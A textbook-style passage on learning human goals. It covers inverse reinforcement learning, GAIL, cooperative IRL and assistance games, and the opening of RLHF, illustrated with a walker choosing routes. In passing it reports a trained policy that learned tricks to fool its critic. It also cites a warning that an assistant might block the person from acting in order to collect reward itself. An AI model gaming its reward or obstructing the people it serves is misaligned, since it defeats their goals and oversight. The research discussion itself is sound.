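Feature matching returns a policy and some interim weights, which should not be taken for the walker's goals. The guarantee also covers only the map on which the demonstrations took place. If the bridge opens and the learner keeps matching the old totals, it will never use the bridge, because 90% pavement and 10% shortcut is still the only mixture that gives totals of 2.9 and 0.1. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the walker cares about the neighbour's flowerbed but the list omits it, the learner can match every total and still trample the flowerbed.

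### Maximum-entropy IRL

Usually, many policies match the expert's feature totals. Of the distributions over trajectories that do so, Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the one with the maximum entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}$$

where f(τ) gives the feature totals of trajectory τ, and Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. It is the Boltzmann rule with T = 1, applied to whole trajectories. A demonstrator may now take a worse route sometimes, and how often they do so is evidence about how much worse it is.

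The learner fits w by making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the average log-probability is

$$\nabla_w L = \bar{f}_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}[f(\tau)]$$

or expert feature counts minus learner feature counts. If the expert collects more of some feature than the current model predicts, its weight rises. The fit is complete when the counts agree, so this method also matches features. The two descriptions are equivalent, since, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note, maximising the likelihood of the choices under a linear reward is the mathematical dual of maximising entropy subject to the match. The expensive part is the expectation. The learner has to work out how it would behave under its current reward every time it adjusts the weights.

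For the walker, the ratio of the two probabilities gives

$$w_g - w_t = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

which is one equation for two unknowns. Different solutions disagree about the bridge:

| w_t | w_g | Predicted share of mornings on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 47% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 60% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 99% |

All four reproduce the 90% exactly. Gradient ascent starting with both weights at zero ends at the top row, because each step lowers w_t by as much as it raises w_g. That solution again implies that the walker enjoys a longer walk, and predicts that the pavement will remain the favourite. A designer could rule it out by requiring w_t to be positive, but this requirement would come from the designer's knowledge of people, not from the walks.

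Maximum-entropy IRL returns both a reward and a policy. Its policy on the old map is well determined, but its reward may not be.

### Letting a classifier supply the reward

Feature lists are hard to write for complicated tasks. In 2016, Ho and Ermon removed the need for them with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They showed that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to making the learner visit each state, and take each action there, as often as the expert does. A designer who only wants the policy can aim for this match directly.

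GAIL does so with two neural networks. A discriminator D looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner practises the task and receives a higher reward the more expert-like its behaviour appears to the discriminator. Training alternates between the two. Ho and Ermon's reward uses only the discriminator's estimate that the behaviour is the learner's, but a common variant is easier to interpret:

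$$r = \ln D - \ln(1 - D)$$

For an ideal discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes an action to how often the learner does. If the learner starts by taking each of the walker's routes half the time, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.6 for the pavement and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.6 for the shortcut, so the learner shifts towards the pavement. If it overshoots and takes the pavement 95% of the time, the shortcut has the higher reward. When it matches the walker's 90%, both rewards are zero.

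The discriminator's output is a correction to the current learner. This correction vanishes when the imitation is perfect, so GAIL returns a policy but no lasting reward. Later variants, such as adversarial IRL by Fu, Luo and Levine, restructure the discriminator so that a usable reward remains after training.

As an imitation method, however, GAIL addresses the main weakness of behavioural cloning. A learner that drifts off the road gets a low reward for going where the expert never goes, so it can learn to steer back without anyone labelling the correct steering for that position. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on simulated robots, GAIL generally needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it also needed a lot of practice in the simulator.

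### IRL for language models

Practice is unusually easy to arrange for a language model. The next state is the existing text plus one more word, so the transition function is known exactly, and the model can generate as many trial answers as its developers will pay for. Yet developers have mostly used written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning.

Zeng and colleagues set out the IRL alternative as two nested problems. For any reward r, the inner problem is to find the policy that scores best on r while staying close to a reference model. Its solution is a Boltzmann rule weighted by the reference model's own probabilities:

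$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The outer problem is to find the reward r for which this policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient is again the expert's term minus the learner's, but with the reward model's gradient with respect to its parameters in place of feature counts. In practice, developers train the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, train the policy on that reward, and repeat both steps.

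SFT also maximises the probability of the demonstrations, and the only difference in the objective is that the IRL policy has to be optimal for some reward. If the reward could be any function, this requirement would exclude no policies, because we can compute from any policy a reward for which it is optimal, as in DPO. So any advantage of IRL has to come from somewhere else, such as the learner practising on its own answers, or the reward being easier for a network to learn than the behaviour.

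#### The discriminator that learns style

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tried a simple version without the alternation. They had GPT-4 write demonstrations for two sets of prompts, one testing harmlessness and the other helpfulness. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmlessness demonstrations and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the helpfulness ones, then trained discriminators to act as reward models.

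If a reward model is trained with GPT-4's answers as good examples and the small model's answers as bad ones, it can learn to separate them by style alone, because they differ in format, verb choice and other ways besides quality. Sun and van der Schaar therefore used the small model's answers *after* fine-tuning as the good examples and its answers *before* fine-tuning as the bad ones. The resulting reward model did best of the three kinds they built from demonstrations.

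A reward model learned from demonstrations picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 judged the results. Against the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, these picks won 68% of the time and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 93% and lost 3% on helpfulness. Picks by a reward model trained on preference comparisons were about as good. Against those, the demonstration-based picks won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness, with the rest tied.

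Here the learned reward was useful on its own, since Sun and van der Schaar did no reinforcement learning with it in these tests. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which favours anything that selects for GPT-4's habits. It is also unclear how much the separate reward model added. An ideal discriminator between the fine-tuned model and the same model before fine-tuning would output the log ratio of their probabilities, which is the policy-encoded reward from the DPO literature. One could compute that from the two models without training a discriminator.

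#### Reasoning without a verifier

Later work applies IRL to reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Demonstrations often include only the answer. Cloning the answer properly would require summing its probability over every line of thought that could lead to it, which is infeasible. A learned reward on the answer avoids this sum, and reinforcement learning can then find steps that score well.

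Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model in two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy answers questions. The critic compares each answer with an expert's answer to the same question and must either identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns reward for being right, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks its answer instead. Both earn some reward for a tie, so that training doesn't break down when the policy becomes as good as the expert.

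They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (general mathematics problems), and writing poems to a prompt, which GPT-5 judged against expert poems. The baselines included SFT, repeated rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the preferred one, SFT on reasoning that the model generated to fit the expert's answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable. The critic-trained models beat all of these on every task. On DeepMath at 7 billion parameters, they scored 57.5%, against 49.3% for the best baseline. SFT scored 42.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 44.2%.

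The Countdown results suggest that the gain comes from proposing combinations, checking them and backtracking, which the trained model does and the SFT model doesn't. When the thinking budget increased from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 4,096, the trained model's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3%, while the SFT model's stayed at 40.7%.

Using the critic after training to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath question also raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. But the critic compares pairs of answers and shares its weights with the policy, so it isn't quite a separate reward function. Cai and colleagues also report that its preferences can change greatly during training, and that they couldn't extract a stable set of criteria from it. Half of its training questions came from a store of the policy's past answers. Without this store,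 the policy cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, and accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as SFT.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward for the reasoning itself. Their critic is a separate network that can score every token. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The table compares SFT, IRL and reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks the answer. The IRL results are for the version that usually did best, in which the critic scores only the end of each solution.

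| Study | Task and model | SFT | IRL | Program checks answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| | DeepMath, Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| | Poetry (wins against expert), Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
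| | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| | MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Fanconi and colleagues' method beats SFT in seven of their nine cases, but only the arithmetic gains are large. The other four gains are under 2 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

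The arithmetic gains also depend heavily on comparing final answers with the expert's. To stop the critic from learning style, Fanconi and colleagues count the learner's own solutions as good examples if they reach the expert's final answer, and as bad examples if they don't. In a test on a smaller model, this rule raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. For school arithmetic, this comparison is what a verifier does, although they call the method verifier-free because the answer comes from the demonstration. Poetry is better evidence that IRL can work without a verifier because it has no correct answer to compare, though the poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences.

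Fanconi and colleagues' reward is clearly useful apart from the policy. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised a badly trained policy from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the 85.8% that another version of the method reached with a single try. For the three arithmetic policies in the table, the gain was between 1.5 and 3 points.

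The token-level scores can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct arithmetic solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, the drop came within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the critic had seen similar artificial errors in training, so this result may overstate how well it would find natural ones.

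### What IRL takes for granted

All these methods need a demonstrator who is close to optimal. In the language-model experiments, this assumption makes GPT-4's or GPT-5's answers, including any flaws, the standard of quality.

The learner must also know how actions lead to outcomes, or be able to find out by practising, which is trivial when generating text but difficult when driving a car. It must account for the person's beliefs about outcomes too, because people act on what they believe. A walker who wrongly thinks that the shortcut across the grass takes four minutes will avoid it even if they don't mind walking on grass, and a learner with an accurate map will wrongly infer that they dislike grass.

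Finally, IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if no one were watching. The walker takes whichever route suits them that morning, and the machine infers the reward afterwards. A person who knew that a machine was learning from them might instead make a wide detour around the flowerbed to show that it matters. A machine that treated this as an ordinary walk would misjudge how much the person minds the extra minutes. The machine also has no way to ask which of the four rows in the bridge table is right, although a single question might settle it.

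## Learning the goal together with the person: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats person and machine as two players on the same side, which allows for the deliberate detour and the clarifying question. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually value. Later papers often call CIRL an assistance game.

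Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues see two faults in the simple plan of inferring a person's reward and then maximising it. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own, so a robot that learns people want coffee in the morning will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective should be to maximise the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be, and learning should change only its estimate of what the person wants.

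The other fault, IRL's assumption that people act as if alone, is harder to fix. A person making coffee alone would do it efficiently, but this is a slow way to teach someone else. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out the spare coffee and show what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long, and a good learner would ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

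So the machine should serve the person's reward without adopting it, and should act on the fact that it is uncertain what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should not put a specific purpose into a machine at all, and should build machines that provably converge on the right purpose as they go along. (Whether this uncertainty gives a machine reason to let people switch it off is a question for a later section.)

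### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has a set of states S and a discount factor γ, like any Markov decision process, but each next state now depends on what both players do. Its new parts are:

- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the robot, A^R
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on which parameters θ are the true ones
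- a prior P₀, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and which both players know

At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

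Teaching and learning arise without being written into this formula, because a robot that knows more about θ can earn more reward for both players.

For the walker, θ is the pair of weights on time and grass. Suppose a route-planning app knows that w_t = 1 and considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the walker minds grass (w_g = 3.2) or doesn't (w_g = 0). Under the Boltzmann rule, a walker who minds grass takes the pavement with probability 0.90, and one who doesn't takes it with probability 0.27. After seeing the walker take the pavement once, the app applies Bayes' rule:

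$$P(\text{minds grass} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

So far this is IRL. But a walker who knows the app is learning has a reason to exaggerate. They might nearly always take the pavement if they mind grass and nearly always take the shortcut if they don't, even on mornings when they would normally have chosen the other route. If this changes the probability of taking the pavement to 0.99 for a walker who minds grass and 0.05 for one who doesn't, one walk on the pavement raises the app's belief that they mind grass to 0.95.

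This only works if the app assumes the walker is trying to teach it. If it assumes ordinary walking, its estimate stays at 0.77. Assuming teaching when there is none is a worse mistake. A walker who doesn't mind grass and isn't teaching still takes the pavement on 27% of mornings, and an app that interprets this as teaching will wrongly assign a 95% probability to the walker minding grass.

### Reducing two players to one

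Planning cooperation between players who know different things is NEXP-complete in general, and the usual algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL is easier, because only one player has private information and receives all of it at the start.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take the pavement if you mind grass, and otherwise take the shortcut". The human applies the rule to their own θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ.

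The coordinator is a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which general algorithms already exist. Each hidden state combines a world state and a θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The reduction to a POMDP also means that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

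The reduced problem is still difficult. With 10 possible rewards and 5 human actions, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, at every step. The proof also assumes that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this is clearly infeasible with real people, and leave open how two independent players would reach compatible strategies.

Most later work avoids this difficulty by fixing a model of the person in advance. The simulated person becomes part of the environment, and the machine looks for the best response to that person's behaviour. This is also a POMDP, with the machine as the only decision-maker, but its solution is only as good as the model of the person.

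### Why expert behaviour can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that people should sometimes demonstrate something other than their best work. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

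Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51, about 4.1 more than before.

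An expert working alone makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. In the best joint strategy, the person does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. This proves the general claim that expert demonstration need not be the best response to a robot that learns by IRL. (After the lesson, the robot should act as if θ equalled its average under the robot's belief. This holds because the reward is linear in θ and no more information will arrive.)

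Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid, and the robot infers a reward by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then starts again from a random square and has to collect reward alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest at one point on the map. One kind of demonstrator simply collects as much reward as possible. The other, the instructive demonstrator, chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

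$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where φ(τ) gives the demonstration's feature totals, φ_θ gives the totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and η sets how much reward to sacrifice for teaching.

They tested both demonstrators on 500 random reward functions with 3 features and another 500 with 10. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost because its estimate was imperfect, the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the true and estimated rewards. All three differences were highly significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). In one example map, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, while the instructive demonstrator visits both good areas.

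Teaching also worked best when the robot modelled the person's actions as moderately noisy. A robot that models them as random learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that models them as perfect can't distinguish between the many rewards that share the same best trajectory.

No people took part. The instructive demonstrator was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, and few users will know this. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption because they are trying to help.

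Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot which expects ordinary expert behaviour may leave the person no way to correct it. In their example, the person and robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes from the game Tetris. Two blocks are already stacked, and the next must go at the side for shape A but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The robot assumes that an expert building B would choose the side half the time, so a block at the side is only twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot started with a 30% belief in A, its belief rises to 46%, and it completes shape B. A block on top would also have led to B, so the person can't get shape A whatever they do.

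A robot that expects the person to teach it avoids this problem. Someone who wants B can signal it by placing a block on top, so a block placed at the side can signal A, whatever the robot believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives optimal play in a class of games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

Earlier researchers worried that these robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot which reads more into people's actions also gives them more control over it. That is a fair point about someone trying to steer the robot, but it doesn't help the walker who took the pavement for no particular reason.

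### AssistanceZero: ten to the power of 400 possible houses

Researchers had long studied assistance games mainly in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one based on the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the blueprint. Both can place and break blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are invalid at any one time. Each correct placement or removal earns a shared reward of 1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The blueprints came from a dataset of houses that people had built, with some held back for testing.

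Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model and trained an assistant against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant contributed nothing to the house, and the simulated person needed 203 actions with it, compared with 200 without it. They attribute this failure to the noisy reward, which depends partly on the person's actions, and to the fact that even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could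 earn the reward itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. Searching ahead requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth, and here both depend on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Its neural network therefore has four outputs:

1. a policy, which suggests promising actions
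2. a value, which estimates the future reward
3. a prediction of the goal, as the probability of each block type at each position
4. a prediction of the person's next action

The search uses the last two to simulate what might happen. During training, the simulator has access to the blueprint and the person's actual moves, so it can supply the correct answers for both. With the human model used for PPO, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain its advantage.

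#### Which simulated person to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models. Two were reinforcement learners trained to build houses alone, one of which approximated a Boltzmann-rational person. Three were behavioural clones of real players, trained on 18 sessions with five people who played alone, with an experienced human assistant, or both. The last three used a method called piKL to combine each clone with a search for moves that earn reward.

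| Human model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with assistant | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
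| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

*Prediction error is the average log loss on real people's actions, so lower is better. The last column is for building alone.*

The reinforcement learners build far faster than people and predict their actions badly. The clones predict people's actions well but build too slowly, probably because their small errors compound, as behavioural cloning theory suggests. The piKL models build at close to human speed and also predict people's actions well. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the two reinforcement learners produced the worst. This is strong evidence against using the Boltzmann rule as a default human model, at least for a long task with thousands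 of possible moves.

#### Results, and the missing comparison with RLHF

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with the last piKL model and compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first, which resembles a code-completion tool, learned to predict the human model's moves in 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the blueprint. The second started from that predictor and received SFT on the human assistant's moves.

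The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the SFT assistant and 179 with the assistance-game assistant. The SFT assistant built 3% of the house, and the assistance-game assistant built 26%. However, the test used the same human model that the assistance-game assistant had trained with. The SFT assistant was also trained on only about nine sessions of human assistance, while the assistance-game assistant could train for as long as its developers chose.

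A study with 16 real people addresses the worry about the human model. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the assistance-game assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the SFT assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

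Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they tested only the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before RLHF, not full RLHF. They explain that RLHF for chatbots usually compares responses that differ only in the last message. The Minecraft equivalent would be to compare single moves, but over half of an assistant's moves are steps in some direction, and nobody can say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. They add that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. These are reasonable grounds for leaving the comparison out, although people could have compared longer stretches of play. The experiment shows that training in an assistance game can beat imitation from a few sessions, but leaves open whether it can beat RLHF.

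### How much a fast algorithm can promise

AssistanceZero works well in Minecraft but comes with no guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an efficient algorithm could guarantee in a simpler, repeated version of the game. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see their shared reward, a number between 0 and 1.

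A policy for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each action. With 10 preferences, 5 human actions and 5 responses, there are already 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the players earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

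$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)})$$

Their algorithms run in polynomial time and make this regret per round negligible in the long run for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do this for any larger α unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This impossibility result covers the worst case, so particular games may be much easier.

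The 63% comes from a property called submodularity. An assistant policy amounts to a menu of pairs, each made up of a human action and the assistant's response to it. The person picks the pair that best suits their preference. A new pair adds less to a long menu than to a short one, because the long menu is more likely to contain something good already. For problems with this property, fast algorithms can achieve at least 63% of the best possible value.

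Regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person signal a new policy through a sequence of actions, regret grows in proportion to √T, and halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds.

The guarantee requires the person to run a particular algorithm that keeps their behaviour stable for long periods, so that the assistant can adapt to it. The assistant also observes the reward after each round, which removes much of the difficulty of learning what somebody wants. The guarantee is therefore better suited to pairs of programs than to a program and a person.

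### Language models as assistants

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how developers could train a chatbot in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant trained this way should learn to ask questions when a request is unclear, because the reward comes at the end of the conversation rather than after each reply.

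*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes close to this plan. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask a simulated user about the picture they have in mind and then write a description for an image generator. The reward depends on how well the result fits what the user wanted. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

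*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game without any training. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might mean and weigh each possibility against the conversation so far. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act with those answers, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

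The same calculation applies to the walker now that the bridge is open. With w_t = 1, rewards are in minutes of walking. If the walker is equally likely to mind grass or not, the app's best recommendation is the bridge, with a reward of −2.5. If the app asks first, it can send a walker who doesn't mind grass over the shortcut, with a reward of −2, so the average rises to −2.25. The question is therefore worth 15 seconds. After one ordinary walk on the pavement, it is worth about 7 seconds, and after a walk meant as a lesson, less than 2. If answering takes ten seconds, the app should ask only at the beginning.

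In a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often concluded that asking was pointless. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests.

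That reliance on simulated users is common, and it brings back the human-model problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants this way consistently use role-playing language models as the users, and studies how the choice of simulator affects the assistant's work with real people. The Minecraft results suggest the choice could matter a great deal.

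### Where do the prior and the known reward come from?

Leike and colleagues objected in 2018 that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. If the prior omits the flowerbed, CIRL cannot learn that the flowerbed matters, however many detours the person takes around it. IRL has the same limitation when its feature list omits the flowerbed.

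A prior is easier to get right than a reward, since it only has to give the true reward a reasonable probability. It can also come from data. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on houses that people had built, and their assistant could help with houses it had never seen. But all of these goals were arrangements of the same ten block types on the same grid, and human goals in general don't share a format.

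*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose possible goals in plain words and revise them during a conversation. REVOIR takes a similar approach. Nobody has to list the goals in advance, and a language model would probably include flowerbeds. The drawback is that the prior over goals then comes from the language model, which makes it hard to inspect.

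In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant without inferring a reward. They use only existing text to train it to increase people's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

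Leike and colleagues' other, more fundamental objection is that CIRL assumes people observe their own reward. If they did, they could tell the machine what it was, and ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. In reality, people are often unaware of many of their preferences. Computing the optimal pair of policies is also unrealistic, because the designer can't dictate how people will behave towards the machine.

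Part of this objection can be answered. People who can't write down a reward function may still know what they want, and a game in which they communicate it through actions, corrections and answers is a reasonable model of that situation. Using a fixed model of human behaviour also removes the need to dictate how people act. In principle, that model could even describe people who are mistaken about their own preferences, as long as it predicted what they would do.

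The experiments don't test this, however. Laidlaw and colleagues displayed the blueprint on the participants' screens, and the participants in the image study had a reference picture. Both groups knew their goals exactly and could have shared them if the rules had allowed it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' theorems also assume that the person sees their preference in every round. None of this work deals with a walker who has never wondered whether they mind grass, though such a walker might still be able to say that today's route was worse than yesterday's.

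## Learning a reward from human judgements: RLHF and DPO

Anyone who watches a one-legged robot attempt a backflip twice can say which attempt looks more like one, even though nobody can demonstrate the move for it and few people could write a reward function for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the older idea of learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, which gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its modern form. They describe it as a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state a preference, which requires less of people than the games in the previous section.

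Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than a person can practically score. Christiano and colleagues therefore collect a small number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use the reward model to score the rest.

Leike and colleagues made this the centre of their research programme and gave reasons for its two assumptions:

- **A machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.** Most people manage to learn what others want, and neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. Leike and colleagues concede that such networks do badly on unfamiliar inputs, but say that this doesn't contradict the assumption. That seems generous, because a policy in search of high reward will tend to produce unfamiliar behaviour.
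- **For many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.** "Easier" can mean less work or fewer insights. Even yes-or-no questions stop being an exception once the user also wants an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to find.

If the second assumption holds, people can train a machine to do things they can't do themselves. They only have to recognise a good result, and reinforcement learning finds the actions that produce it. A demonstrator would have to know those actions already.

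### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In RLHF, developers collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes, fit a reward model to them, and train a policy to score well on the reward model.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If a person compares answers y and y′ to a prompt x, the probability that they prefer y is

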